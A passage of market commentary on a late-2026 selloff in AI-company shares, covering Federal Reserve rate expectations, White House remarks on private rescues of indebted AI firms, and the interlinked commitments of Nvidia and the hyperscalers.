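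Texas let permits resume after the first big fall in share prices, but Hinojosa's campaign had expected this before the vote, so share prices probably had little influence on the decision.

The Federal Reserve did not help investors either. Just after 5 November, traders took 0.15 percentage points off the total rate increases they expected by June 2027, but they still expected an increase in December. According to Brown, Trump told reporters that Fed chairman Kevin Warsh had called him to praise the economy, and complained that Warsh would now want to raise interest rates. Warsh has a reason to keep raising them while inflation is above 3%, even if growth slows.

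The White House has discussed only private rescues. On 2 November, three days before the first big fall, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said there was no risk of a wholesale selloff. He acknowledged that some AI companies were heavily indebted, but said that richer companies in the industry could buy them or lend them money, according to 东方财富网's *白宫高官给AI市场“灭火”* (2026). This could work if one or two companies failed. It would be much harder in a general downturn, because the richer companies own shares in the weaker ones, lend to them and sell to them. Torsten Slok of Apollo links Nvidia alone to about $700 billion of such commitments, and the hyperscalers' free cash flow has fallen by 70% in a year.
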